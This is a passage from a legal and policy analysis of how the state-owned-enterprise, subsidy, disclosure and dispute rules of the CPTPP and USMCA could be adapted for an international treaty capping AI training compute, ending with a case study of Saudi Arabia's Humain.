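
### National security

The security exceptions in the CPTPP (Article 29.2) and the USMCA (Article 32.2) cover every chapter, including those on state-owned enterprises, which have no security exception of their own. A government may withhold information if it determines that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also apply measures that it "considers necessary" to protect those interests.

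These words leave the judgement largely to the government that relies on them. The older exception in Article XXI of the GATT also uses the phrase "considers necessary", but for most purposes limits it to listed situations, such as trade in arms and emergencies in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether one of those situations existed. The CPTPP and the USMCA have no such list, so a panel could probably check little more than whether the government was acting in good faith.

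Without a security exception, a trade agreement could force governments to disclose military secrets or keep supplying an enemy, and they would be unlikely to sign it. But the same exception could defeat an AI treaty, because many governments regard advanced AI as a matter of essential security. A government could order its laboratory to exceed the treaty's cap, call the order necessary for its security and refuse to answer questions about it.

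The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has no general security exception, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing party must explain what those events are. An AI treaty could combine a similar clause with confidentiality rules for sensitive technical information.

### A laboratory with chips and no customers

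Suppose a government wholly and directly owns a laboratory that has computing hardware worth US$4 billion, receives a grant of US$600 million a year, and earns US$15 million a year from licences and consultancy. The laboratory passes the ownership test, but it is not a state-owned enterprise because it operates on a non-profit basis.

If the government now told the laboratory to become a profitable business, the laboratory might meet the definition, but its sales of US$15 million are only about 11 million SDRs, a twentieth of the 221 million threshold. Even if its sales jumped to US$400 million in 2028 and stayed there, it would be exempt from the main duties until 2031, when all three previous years would be above the threshold.

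Some of the chapter's duties cover the wider class of state enterprises, so they would apply to the laboratory even as a non-profit body. For example, if the government authorised it to license other developers' models, Article 17.3 would apply to its licensing decisions. If the laboratory gave cheap computing time to a large state-owned company, the government would have to ensure that the subsidy did not harm another member's trade interests. Nothing in the chapter would limit the laboratory's own training runs.

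How much hardware a state-owned firm owns has little effect on whether these rules exempt it. The CPTPP mentions a company's total assets only as information another member may request, and the article that allows the request does not apply to companies below the revenue threshold.

### A threshold in computing power

For an AI treaty, a better measure of size would be the computing power a developer has or uses. If each of the laboratory's chips cost US$40,000, including servers and networking, US$4 billion would buy 100,000 of them. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the laboratory could perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ in a 90-day run. Within 29 days, it would pass 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report their models.

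Like the revenue threshold, this threshold would exempt small bodies, such as a university department with a few hundred chips, which would fall far below it. If the treaty counted planned runs or installed hardware, the threshold would also apply before a dangerous run was finished. The rule about previous years should be reversed, so that a developer stays covered if it exceeded the threshold in any one period of the past three years.

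Negotiators would first have to decide whether to count chips, operations or both. Inspectors can check chips more easily, using sales records, electricity use and visits to data centres. But a developer may rent its computing power and own no chips, and a company with many chips may use them only to run existing models. Counting operations measures training directly, but it depends on records kept by the developer or its cloud provider. A treaty could cover developers that exceed either threshold. It could also set a common unit for chips of different speeds and a rule for counting low-precision arithmetic, which needs less hardware per operation.

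Governments could also split training between state laboratories. One might train a model for 20 days and pass it to a sister laboratory for another 20, with each staying below 10²⁶ operations. The treaty would have to count all the computing power used on a model since training began, whoever supplied it. It would be harder to decide how to count a small model that learns from the outputs of a larger one, or a model that performs better because its operator uses more computing power on each answer.

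The hardest problem is keeping the threshold up to date. Trade negotiators raise fixed revenue thresholds because inflation gradually makes them too low, but a fixed computing threshold would become too high as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that once needed 8 × 10²⁶. To keep covering models of the same ability, the parties would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level over those three years, and each cut would bring in more developers.

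No institution publishes an agreed index of training efficiency as the IMF does for prices, and the companies with the best evidence often keep it secret. The parties could agree on a fixed yearly reduction in the computing threshold, but it might prove too fast or too slow. Or they could let a technical body set the figure, which would give that body considerable power over which developers the treaty covered. The CPTPP's members settled their 2022 threshold months late even though they had a formula and an official source of data. A similar delay in setting a computing threshold could leave several training runs uncovered.

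## What the state must ensure its enterprises do

When a company meets the definition of a state-owned enterprise and no exemption applies, the CPTPP and the USMCA impose duties on the government, not on the company. Most of these duties require the government to "ensure" that the company behaves in certain ways, while others restrict what the government itself may do.

| Duty | What the government must do | When the duty applies | What another government must show |
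|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority (CPTPP 17.3, USMCA 22.3) | Ensure that the company acts consistently with the whole agreement | The company uses governmental power that the state gave it | The state gave the company the power, and the company's act would have breached the agreement if the state had done it |
| Market conduct (CPTPP 17.4, USMCA 22.4) | Ensure that the company trades on commercial terms and does not discriminate | The company engages in commercial activities | An uncommercial decision, or worse treatment of a foreign supplier or customer |
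| The state's own subsidies (CPTPP 17.6.1, USMCA 22.6.4) | Not harm another member's interests by subsidising its state-owned companies | The government helps such a company on better than market terms | The subsidy, the harm and the causal link between them |
| Subsidies between companies (CPTPP 17.6.2, USMCA 22.6.5) | Ensure that its companies do not cause such harm | One state company subsidises another | The same, without proof that the government took part |
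| Banned subsidies (USMCA 22.6.1 to 22.6.3) | Not give them, and ensure that its companies do not | The recipient mainly makes or sells goods other than electricity | A subsidy of a forbidden kind, but no harm |

### Governmental power

Article 17.3 of the CPTPP closely follows NAFTA's rule on delegated authority but extends it to every obligation in the agreement, including, as Matsushita and Lim note, the duties not to discriminate between foreign countries or in favour of domestic producers. It also applies to authority that a government has "directed" a company to carry out, which suggests an order can be enough without a statute. The rule still does not cover a minister's order to do something commercial, because the company must be exercising governmental authority.

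The USMCA version refers to a general rule near the start of the agreement, Article 1.4 (World Trade Institute, *United States*, 2018). This rule requires a government to ensure that any "person" to whom it has delegated governmental authority respects the government's obligations. The rule therefore covers a private company with licensing powers even if the state owns none of it.

The CPTPP's investment chapter, by contrast, applies a member's investment obligations directly to "measures adopted or maintained by" any person exercising governmental authority delegated by a central, regional or local government (Article 9.2.2(b), in DFAT's *Investment*). Suppose a state-owned port company has the power to issue building permits and refuses one to an investor because she is foreign. Under Article 17.3, the state's responsibility depends on whether the government ensured that the company behaved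 properly, but under Article 9.2.2(b) the refusal itself counts against the state, even if the government supervised the company well.

Article 9.2.2(b) thus works much like an attribution rule confined to one chapter, and its content is close to Article 5 of the ILC Articles. The clause in *Al Tamimi* had the same design, and the tribunal took it to exclude attribution based on state control. A tribunal could read the CPTPP the same way.

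Under a footnote to Article 9.2.2(b), governments delegate authority under their own law, including through "a government order, directive or other action". This wording would have helped the investor in *Mesa Power*, who had to rely on a minister's formal direction. An official's hint would probably not qualify, since the action must transfer governmental authority or authorise its exercise.

If Article 17.3 required only careful supervision, a government would have only a weak argument that it prevails over the stricter rule in the CPTPP's investment chapter. Article 9.3 gives other chapters priority only where they are inconsistent with the investment chapter, and a state that meets the stricter rule also meets the milder one.

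### Buying and selling

Article 17.4 requires a government to ensure that its state-owned companies consider price, quality, availability and the other factors that a private firm in the same business would normally weigh. The government must also ensure that they treat other members' suppliers and customers no worse than domestic ones. Matsushita and Lim trace the concern behind these duties to a World Trade Organization dispute over Canadian grain, in which the Appellate Body observed that a government could otherwise avoid its duties by trading through a state enterprise.

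For example, a state-owned cloud company might rent out chips at $2 an hour to local AI laboratories and $3 an hour to a foreign-owned one. The foreign owners' government would have to show that the company was a state-owned enterprise, that renting out chips was a commercial activity and that the foreign-owned laboratory got worse terms. It would not have to show that any official chose the prices. The company might have a defence if the local laboratories had signed longer contracts, since Article 17.4.3 allows different prices, and even a refusal to sell, for commercial reasons.

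A public service mandate can also excuse uncommercial behaviour. A state postal company may run a loss-making rural service because the law requires it, but it may not use that mandate to discriminate against foreign-owned customers in the country. Another footnote excludes share purchases, so Article 17.4 does not govern the price a state company pays for shares in an AI developer.

### State assistance

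Both agreements call subsidies to state-owned companies "non-commercial assistance". The definition in Global Affairs Canada's text of the CPTPP covers grants, cheap loans, share purchases that no private investor would make, and goods or services on better than commercial terms, which would include cheap computing time.

Suppose a state telecoms company lets a state-owned AI developer use its data centre at a tenth of the market price. Under the CPTPP, the complaining government must show that the developer got this help because the state owns or controls it, for example because only state-owned companies could apply. The USMCA's test is easier to meet, because the complaining government only has to show that the help went to a limited number of companies, even if some were private.

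The complaining government must then prove harm. It might show that the developer's share of a foreign market rose significantly, normally over at least a year, or that the developer significantly undercut its rivals' prices there. A constant share can also be evidence of harm if it would otherwise have fallen. A footnote in the World Trade Institute's text of the CPTPP requires an examination of other possible causes, so the developer's government could reply that the developer's model succeeded because it was better. The complaint would fail if the developer sold its services only at home, because Article 17.6.4 deems such sales harmless.

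The government is in breach whoever provided the help, but the provider determines which duty it breached. If a ministry had supplied the computing time, the government would have breached its own duty not to cause harm. Because the telecoms company supplied it, the government breached its duty to ensure that its companies don't cause harm. A government can also provide assistance indirectly, including when it "entrusts or directs" a private company to provide it. Establishing that a government entrusted or directed a company resembles the test in Article 8 of the ILC Articles and again requires proof of an instruction.

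The USMCA goes further for companies that mainly make or sell goods other than electricity. The International Trade Administration's text of the agreement bans state companies from lending to a state-owned company that is uncreditworthy, meaning it could not get long-term finance from ordinary commercial lenders. It also bans assistance to a company that is insolvent or likely to miss debt payments within 12 months, unless there is a credible restructuring plan. Finally, it bans debt-for-share swaps that a private investor would not normally accept. Builders of general infrastructure are exempt, and Mexico obtained an exception for rescues of its state oil and gas companies.

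These bans require no evidence about market shares or prices. Trade negotiators evidently accepted that some assistance was harmful enough to forbid outright, a useful precedent for AI.

### Result or diligence

A government breaches a duty of result whenever its company does what the treaty forbids, but it breaches a duty of diligence only if it did too little to prevent the conduct. Neither trade agreement specifies which of these duties "shall ensure" creates. The *UPS* tribunal read NAFTA's wording as a duty of result, while the *Amto* tribunal read similar words in the Energy Charter Treaty as a duty to create the conditions for compliance.

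The leading authority on the phrase "responsibility to ensure" is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where companies may mine only if a state sponsors them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states a "responsibility to ensure" that the companies they sponsor follow the rules. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which manages the mining, asked the Chamber what this meant.

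The Chamber held that the duty to "ensure" was an obligation of conduct, not of result. A sponsoring state must make its best possible efforts but is not liable merely because a miner broke the rules. In the Chamber's view, drafters often use "ensure" when it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state. The French and Spanish versions of the Convention supported this reading, because their verbs suggest watching over something. The Convention also expressly excuses a state that has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures.

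The standard is still demanding. The state must pass laws and enforce them. A sponsorship contract with the miner is not enough, because other states cannot rely on it and may never see it. The state must also keep its measures under review, apply stricter ones to riskier activities, and respond to plausible signs of danger even when the science is incomplete. A comment published by ASIL, the American Society of International Law, calls the Chamber's account of these elements possibly the strongest part of the opinion from an environmental perspective. The full tribunal later applied due diligence to fishing. Its opinion, *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC* (vLex), requires a state to take the necessary measures, including enforcement, to ensure that ships flying its flag obey the fishing laws of the coastal states concerned.

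The trade chapters may require more than diligence. The seabed opinion relied partly on an express excuse for diligent states, which neither Article 17.4 nor Article 17.6 contains. The Chamber's reasoning also concerned private persons, whereas a trade chapter's duties mostly relate to companies whose votes or boards the government controls. Holding a government to the result is more reasonable when it can dismiss the company's directors.

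Two footnotes in the CPTPP support the same reading. One lets members meet their duty to stop monopolies from abusing their position in other markets if they enforce general competition law. The other provides that regulators' impartiality depends on "a pattern or practice", so one biased decision would not be a breach. The drafters softened "ensure" in these two places but not in the main rules on trading and subsidies. The USMCA has neither footnote. Singapore's annex offers some further support. It exempts companies that the government leaves alone, which makes most sense if the government would otherwise be responsible for decisions it had no part in.

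The text of the trade chapters favours a duty of result, though a government has two respectable arguments against this reading. Article 17.6.2, for instance, requires a government to ensure that its state companies "do not cause adverse effects", and a government whose company has caused them has not ensured that. The government could reply that both footnotes begin "For greater certainty", which drafters normally use to clarify a rule, not to depart from it. It could add that the seabed Convention imposes the same responsibility for state enterprises as for private miners.

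### What a duty to ensure leaves out

On either reading, the complaining government does not need to prove attribution. Under the seabed opinion, the Convention does not attribute a miner's conduct to the sponsoring state, which is liable only for its own failure. In the telecoms example, a claimant relying on Article 8 would need evidence that officials told the company to offer cheap computing time, while a claimant relying on Article 17.6.2 needs only evidence of the company's prices and their effects.

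The burden this approach places on the state depends on how strict the duty is. If engineers at a well-supervised state-owned laboratory falsify logs to train a model above a treaty's cap, the run is probably not the state's act under the customary tests, and it does not breach a duty of diligence. The state is responsible only if it has a duty of result. Even then, the ILC Articles excuse a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible, though employee dishonesty would rarely meet that test.

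The seabed Chamber accepted a similar gap. If a diligent state's miner causes damage and cannot pay for all of it, the state does not have to cover the rest. A careless state does not have to cover it either, unless the claimant proves that the carelessness caused the damage. Some governments had argued for residual liability to fill the gap, but the Chamber found no basis for it in the Convention or customary law and suggested a trust fund instead.

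A fund could pay for losses from a forbidden training run, but the laboratory would still have the model. Diligence in an AI treaty would therefore have to include steps after a violation, such as securing or deleting the model. Negotiators should also not copy the Convention's rule that a state is liable only if damage occurs, which departs from customary international law. A model trained above the cap might do no damage for years, or ever, and the other parties would still want to establish that a breach had occurred.

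Some of a sponsoring state's obligations, which the Chamber called "direct obligations", fall outside this gap. They include helping the Seabed Authority control mining and applying a precautionary approach. A state that fails to meet them cannot argue in its defence that it took reasonable measures to control the miner.

### The duties applied to AI

A rule on delegated authority would add little to an AI treaty, because training is rarely a governmental act, but it would cover a state-owned company that licenses other developers' training runs. If the treaty required each state to refuse licences for runs above the cap, and the company granted one, the state would have failed to ensure that the company respected the state's obligations. A rule like Article 9.2.2(b) would make the licence a breach without any inquiry into how the state supervised the company. That seems right, because a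 ministry would otherwise have made the decision.

Negotiators could base a training limit on the structure of Article 17.4 but not on its content. Commercial considerations would not work as a standard, since a private developer might have good commercial reasons to exceed the cap. Negotiators would also have to drop the condition that the company be engaging in commercial activities. They would have to drop Chapter 17's general requirement that the company's activities affect trade or investment between members too, because a training run may affect neither until somebody sells the model. The USMCA also covers activities that "could affect" trade, but that still ties the rule to commerce. The government would still have a duty to ensure that the developers it owns do not exceed the cap.

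A duty of result is reasonable for those developers, because the government can demand the records and stop the run. For private developers, governments would more readily accept a duty of diligence as the seabed Chamber defined it. The treaty would have to specify the licensing, inspection and enforcement that diligence requires, so that governments could not use the lighter duty to avoid the stricter one.

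The treaty should also hold every country to roughly the same standard. The Chamber refused to apply a general lower standard to developing states, because companies from rich countries might set up there to escape stricter controls. AI developers could do the same by renting data centres in the country with the weakest rules.

A reporting duty is closer to the direct obligations in the seabed opinion than to any of the trade chapters' rules on conduct, because the state itself has to send the report. If a treaty required governments to report every run above a certain size, a claimant would have to show only that such a run took place and that no report arrived. The government would need a law requiring developers to notify it of these runs. A contract between a ministry and a laboratory would be a weak substitute, for the reasons the Chamber gave about sponsorship contracts.

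The subsidy rules transfer best to an AI treaty, as a ban on states supplying computing power for prohibited work. The trade agreements already cover the main ways a government might supply it, whether through a ministry, a state company or a private company acting on its direction. Negotiators would have to drop the requirement of harm, as the USMCA's bans do, and the requirement of a favourable price, because a state should not supply computing power for prohibited work even at full cost. They would also have to extend the ban to private recipients, because both trade agreements restrict assistance only when it goes to state-owned companies.

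A supplier may still not know what its customer is doing. Suppose a state-owned data centre rents 20,000 chips to a private laboratory for 60 days. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the laboratory gets about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a cap of 10²⁶. But the laboratory could add 6 × 10²⁵ from its own chips and reach the cap. A ban would have to cover such partial contributions and oblige state suppliers to ask how much computing power has already gone into training the model.

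## Disclosure, evidence and disputes under the trade chapters

To enforce a duty to ensure, a government must be able to find out which foreign companies the duty covers and what they have done. The CPTPP and the USMCA therefore require governments to list their state-owned enterprises and answer written questions about them. Once a dispute reaches a panel, the two sides can ask each other more probing questions, with deadlines for the answers.

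### Lists and written requests

Article 17.10 of the CPTPP requires each new member, within six months, to send the others a list of its state-owned enterprises or publish the list on an official website. The member must update the list every year. A government that sends its list only to the other members has complied, even if investors and rival companies never see it.

Members need not list companies with low revenue. An annex in Global Affairs Canada's text of the CPTPP also exempts nine current members, including Australia, Canada and Japan, from listing companies that belong to provinces, states or cities. Singapore need not list a company that its sovereign wealth funds control if the fund's annual report is public or the company files accounts under international standards.

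Any member can ask another in writing about a particular state-owned enterprise. The reply must give the combined shares and votes that the government and its companies hold, any special shares, and the government titles of officials who serve as officers or directors. It must also give three years of revenue and assets, and any exemptions and immunities the company has under domestic law. The asking government must explain how the company's activities "may be affecting" trade or investment between members. The USMCA requires a "reasoned explanation", but possible future effects are enough.

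Members can also ask about programmes that assist state-owned enterprises. The member that receives the request must name the bodies that give and receive the help, and state the amounts, the interest rates on loans and the prices of any goods or services. A government that supplied a state-owned AI developer with cheap computing time would have to disclose the price if asked. Under the CPTPP, a request must include an explanation of the programme's effect on trade. The USMCA does not require this, and it also allows requests about share purchases on ordinary market terms.

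Both agreements let a government ask about a company only if the company is a state-owned enterprise or government monopoly. A government with a 1 per cent special share in an AI developer can refuse to answer on the ground that the developer is not a state-owned enterprise. The other government would then have to prove control before it could ask for the evidence of control. This is a particular problem under the USMCA, whose test for minority stakes depends on facts that the shareholding government knows best.

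It is less clear what a government may withhold. MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, describes the chapter as having "no requirement to provide confidential business information". That probably reflects Article 29.7 of the CPTPP, a general clause that protects information whose disclosure would break a member's own law, harm the public interest or prejudice a company's legitimate commercial interests. Article 17.10 is milder. It lets a government mark its answer as confidential, and the recipient may not pass it on without consent. The two provisions fit together awkwardly, because governments would seldom need the milder rule if they could always rely on the general clause.

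To limit secrecy, the USMCA requires a government to give reasons for calling information confidential, according to Global Affairs Canada's text of the agreement. As far as its law allows, the government should also not treat the amount of assistance as confidential.

### How well governments have kept the lists

The annual meetings of CPTPP members' officials give a rough record of compliance with the disclosure rules. In July 2021 the CPTPP Committee on State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies noted that some members had not sent that year's list of state-owned enterprises. Japan published its list online, while Canada was willing to publish only if others did the same.

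By September 2022, three of the agreement's eight members at the time, Canada, New Zealand and Viet Nam, had circulated their lists. Australia, Japan, Mexico, Peru and Singapore told the committee that they were still updating theirs. The delay was partly due to the late revenue threshold, which members had agreed to take into account.

In November 2023 the chair reminded all members to send their lists, and New Zealand reported one new company, according to the committee's report for that year. Ministers of the CPTPP (2024) listed progress in updating notifications among the year's milestones, and DFAT records further updates in July 2025.

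These reports partly show which governments were late, but not whether the lists were complete. The chapter does not require any institution to check the lists against share registers, so other members have to notice missing companies themselves, which is harder when the lists are not public. Even less information is available for the USMCA, because its governments may also exchange lists privately.

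### The information procedure

Annex 17-B of the CPTPP and Annex 22-B of the USMCA set out nearly identical procedures for obtaining evidence. The procedures apply only after a panel is established at a government's request, and they cover complaints about commercial conduct or subsidies but not complaints that a company misused delegated authority.

| Step | Time limit | Latest day after the panel's establishment |
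|---|---|---|
| Either government sends written questions to the other | 15 days | Day 15 |
| The other government answers | 30 days from receipt | Day 45 |
| The questioner sends follow-up questions | 15 days from receipt | Day 60 |
| The other government answers these | 30 days from receipt | Day 90 |
| The questioner complains to the panel of non-cooperation | 30 days after the final answers fall due | Day 120 |

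In its questions, a government may ask only for relevant information that is not otherwise readily available, and the panel receives a copy of every question and answer. If one government complains, the other may reply in writing. The panel then considers whether the questions were reasonable and how hard the answering government tried to respond in time.

If the panel finds that a government did not cooperate, it "should draw adverse inferences", meaning it should assume that the missing evidence would have hurt that government's case. The panel can still ask for information itself, but not for information that would support the uncooperative government's case. This stops a government from refusing to answer and then producing only the helpful documents at the end.

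In the previous section's example, a state telecoms company sold cheap computing time to a state-owned AI developer. If the company's government refused to disclose the price, the panel could infer that it was below the market rate. The complaining government would still need evidence on matters where no one had withheld information, such as the developer's sales abroad.

The drafters evidently borrowed from Annex V of the World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement, which has similar wording on adverse inferences. Experience under that agreement suggests that panels may be cautious about drawing them. In a 1999 dispute over Canadian support for aircraft exports, Canada refused to give the panel details of the financing for one sale, and the panel drew no inference from the refusal. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn one itself, but it let the panel's decision stand because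 panels had discretion. The newer annexes use "should", which leaves panels less discretion than that but more than "shall" would.

The CPTPP and the USMCA improve on the WTO's evidence-gathering procedure, their model, by having the governments question each other directly, so that neither can stop the procedure from starting. In the European Union's case over American support for Boeing, the WTO procedure never started because the United States objected, and the Appellate Body held only in 2012 that it should have begun automatically.

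National security is a more serious obstacle. A panel probably could not draw an adverse inference when a government withholds information under the security exception, because that would penalise the government for using a right the agreement gives it. Neither annex addresses this question. It would come up in almost any dispute about an advanced AI laboratory, so an AI treaty would have to settle it expressly, for example by letting a government show sensitive records to a small technical body instead of to its rival.

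### Who can bring a claim

Only governments can bring claims under these chapters. Ma explains in *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP* that a member may use the agreement's general dispute procedure if it considers itself harmed by another member's assistance to a state-owned enterprise. The procedure begins with consultations and can lead to a panel.

Foreign investors can take CPTPP governments to arbitration for breaches of the investment chapter, but not of Chapter 17, which covers state-owned enterprises. The USMCA allows far fewer investor claims than NAFTA did, and only between the United States and Mexico. These claims mostly concern discrimination and direct expropriation, but companies that hold certain government contracts in sectors such as oil, gas and electricity have wider rights. Investors cannot bring claims under Chapter 22, the USMCA's chapter on state-owned enterprises,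 whereas NAFTA let them sue over a state enterprise's use of delegated government authority, as UPS did.

A foreign-owned laboratory that paid a state cloud company more than its local rivals did would therefore have to persuade its own government to take up the case. Governments have other interests to protect in their dealings with each other, so they will not pursue some well-founded complaints.

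### Mexico's energy companies

The closest either chapter has come to a real test involved Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, and CFE, its state electricity company. In July 2021 Canada complained in the CPTPP committee that changes to Mexico's energy sector were harming Canadian investment, and asked how those changes fitted with the chapter on state-owned enterprises. Mexico asked Canada to send its concerns by e-mail. At the committee's next meeting, in September 2022, no member had anything to report on implementation, and by then the argument had moved to the USMCA.

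On 20 July 2022 the United States requested formal consultations with Mexico, and Canada made a similar request. The United States complained that a 2021 law gave CFE's electricity priority on the grid over that of private competitors, and that regulators delayed, refused or revoked private companies' permits. It also objected that Pemex alone had received extra time to meet a limit on sulphur in diesel, and that a new policy on gas pipelines favoured the two state companies.

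Most of the legal claims were about discrimination against American goods and investors. The Chapter 22 claim relied on Article 22.5.2, which requires the regulators of state-owned enterprises to be impartial. The complaint was therefore mainly about legislators, ministries and regulators, which are all organs of the state under Article 4 of the ILC Articles. Even a full ruling would have done little to clarify when a government is responsible for the conduct of its companies. The information procedure would not have applied to the claim about regulators.

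The United States could have asked for a panel after 75 days, in early October 2022. Neither it nor Canada appears to have asked for one, and the governments announced no settlement. In October 2024 Mexico amended its constitution to make Pemex and CFE "public enterprises" instead of "state productive enterprises", and to direct the public electricity company to supply power at the lowest possible price while avoiding profit.

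Mexico could now argue that CFE no longer seeks a profit and so is not a state-owned enterprise. The United States and Canada would have a good reply, because Annex 22-E applies the chapter to Mexico's state productive enterprises by reference to a 2013 constitutional decree and does not mention profit. Still, a government can easily reopen the question of coverage by changing a company's legal purpose.

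No panel appears to have ruled on either chapter. Panels under the two agreements have dealt with Canadian dairy quotas, American tariffs on solar panels, the origin of car parts and Mexican restrictions on genetically modified maize. Interpretations of the definitions, the word "ensure" and the rule on adverse inferences therefore rest on text and analogy. The absence of cases might mean that governments are complying, that they had already put their most contentious companies in the exemption annexes, or that they prefer not to invite scrutiny of their own companies.

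### The agreements in December 2026

A dispute testing the USMCA's chapter on state-owned enterprises looks no closer. The United States declined to renew the agreement on 1 July 2026, but it remains in force subject to annual reviews. According to the National Law Review (2026), the dispute procedures are unchanged, and withdrawal would require six months' written notice, which the United States had not given.

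The Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *T-MEC* (2026) reports that USTR has invited public comments until 12 January 2027 before the next review. Mexico and the United States are negotiating separately over tariffs. The Rio Times' *Mexico Tariff Deal Won't Replace Trade Pact* (2026) lists steel, cars, farm goods, labour and electronic payments on their July agenda, but not energy. A government has less need of a panel if it can threaten tariffs, and less reason to start a case if it fears them.

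CPTPP members have opened accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and are continuing talks with Uruguay. They also plan to update the agreement by mid-2027 in areas such as services, customs and electronic commerce, according to SGGP's *CPTPP launches accession talks with UAE, Indonesia, Philippines* (2026). The update does not include the rules on state-owned enterprises, since the UK government's published version of the review recommends only a study of how such enterprises are defined. The same document proposes talks on artificial intelligence under electronic commerce, so the members are discussing AI and state ownership separately.

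### China's application

China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021, and much of the debate over its application concerns its state sector. The members judge applicants by the Auckland Principles, which the Japan Economic Foundation summarises as upholding the agreement's high standards, considering an applicant's record on its trade commitments and deciding by consensus. Any one member can therefore block China's accession. In June, Ministers of the CPTPP (2026) recalled that they had found the three new candidates, which did not include China, in line with these principles. Taiwan, Ecuador, Ukraine, Cambodia and Argentina have also applied, according to UA.News' *CPTPP begins accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines*.

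Ma, a doctoral researcher in Beijing, argues that China is moving towards the rules. In July 2025 its central government, the State Council, told authorities nationwide to adopt 77 measures first tried in free trade zones. One requires designated monopolies to buy and sell on commercial terms, as Article 17.4 does, and another improves disclosure by state-owned enterprises.

Ma concedes that China does not yet fully meet CPTPP standards. Its subsidy reviews cover subsidies from government authorities, but not those that state companies give each other, which Article 17.6.2 regulates. The reviews also do not cover effects in foreign markets. Ma proposes that Chinese bodies report subsidies for business abroad to a reviewing authority, which would normally decide within 60 days. Its opinions would be recommendations, so the reviews would help the government spot likely breaches without obliging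 anyone to stop.

Supporters of China's admission can argue that membership would require its government, for the first time under rules of this kind, to answer questions about its companies. But Article 17.10 covers the *government* titles of officials on a company's board, so a director whose only outside post was in the Communist Party might not appear in the answer. And Ma lists stronger party leadership of state companies among the aims of the same reforms.

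### What AI developers' governments could disclose

Most of the items in Article 17.10 would be useful in an AI treaty, though few could be used unchanged. The right-hand column is a proposal.

| What the trade chapters ask for | A version for AI developers |
|---|---|
| The state's shares and votes in a state-owned enterprise | The same for every developer above a computing threshold, even if the state says it has no control |
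| Special shares and voting rights | The same, with a record of each time the state used them |
| Government titles of officers and directors | Posts in government or a ruling party |
| Revenue and total assets | Chips that the developer owns or rents, and computing power used in large training runs |
| Exemptions and immunities under domestic law | Exemptions from AI licensing and safety rules |
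| Assistance on favourable terms | All computing power from state bodies, whatever the price |
| No equivalent | Government contracts to train or develop models |

The items on shares, votes and board posts would transfer most easily to an AI treaty. They change slowly, governments already hold the information, and outsiders can often check it against company registers. Governments will resist giving details of chips and training runs, which may reveal commercial or military plans, so a treaty might require them to report those details to a technical body and make public only whether a developer is above the threshold.

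A government should not have to explain an effect on trade when it requests information, but some limit would be sensible because rivals could otherwise use requests to map each other's industries. It would probably be enough to let any government ask about any developer above the threshold, but only for the listed items.

Timing matters more for AI than for trade. Article 17.10 requires an answer "promptly" but sets no deadline in days. Under Annex 17-B, a 90-day training run that began the day the panel was established would end just as the last answers fell due. An AI treaty would need to require notice before a large run starts and set short deadlines for answering questions while it is under way.

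The rule on adverse inferences could be the most valuable part to copy, if it also applied to disputes about attribution. To prove attribution under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, the complaining state needs records held by the other state. The test would be much easier to use if a panel could treat an unjustified refusal to produce them as evidence of an instruction. A government that had given no instructions might have no records to produce, so the panel should also have to consider, as under the trade annexes, whether the questions were reasonable and whether the government made an honest effort to answer.

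## How real AI developers fare under each test

Real AI developers have more complicated links to states than the invented companies used earlier to compare the definitions, which had simple shareholdings. Six developers show the range: Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund controls; Sber, a Russian bank that is majority state-owned; the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body of the Abu Dhabi government; Zhipu, a listed Chinese laboratory with some state investors; ByteDance, a Chinese platform company with a subsidiary in which the state holds a small special shareholding; and OpenAI, a private American laboratory with defence contracts.

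The United States, a party to the USMCA, is the only one of the developers' home countries that belongs to any of the three treaties. For developers based elsewhere, the answers are predictions of how the same wording would apply. These predictions could matter in practice for TII, Zhipu and ByteDance, because the United Arab Emirates has opened talks to join the CPTPP and China has applied. The ownership information for Humain and Zhipu dates from 2026. For the other four developers it is well known but dates from 2025 or earlier, so a later share sale could change an answer.

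"Covered" means different things under different tests. If a company meets a trade treaty's definition, its government has some duties regarding the company's commercial conduct. The customary tests determine whether a training run above an AI treaty's cap would be the state's own act.

### Humain

Saudi Arabia's crown prince launched Humain in May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), according to the press release *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). Aramco, the state oil company, has since bought 49 per cent through a wholly owned subsidiary, and PIF keeps 51 per cent (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). The government and PIF together own about 97 per cent of Aramco, so the state's economic interest in Humain is close to 99 per cent.

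Yet the state may not directly hold any Humain shares. If PIF counts as part of the government, the state directly owns 51 per cent and Humain clearly meets the CPTPP's definition. If PIF is a separate enterprise, Humain qualifies only if the government "controls" the votes that PIF casts. Humain would qualify under Matsushita and Lim's broad reading of "controls", which is the better reading, though a government could contest it.

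The USMCA's definition clearly covers Humain because it counts indirect holdings. USTR's model text also covers Humain, but only through its general test of control. The model traces ownership through "public enterprises", and PIF may not be one because it mostly invests. Aramco is certainly commercial, but it holds less than half of Humain.

Humain sells computing and AI services to companies and government bodies, and it has a preliminary agreement to supply data centre capacity to the cloud company Nebius, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. That makes it a commercial company. The CPTPP's exclusion for sovereign wealth funds would not cover Humain, even if PIF itself qualified, because the exclusion does not extend to the businesses a fund owns.

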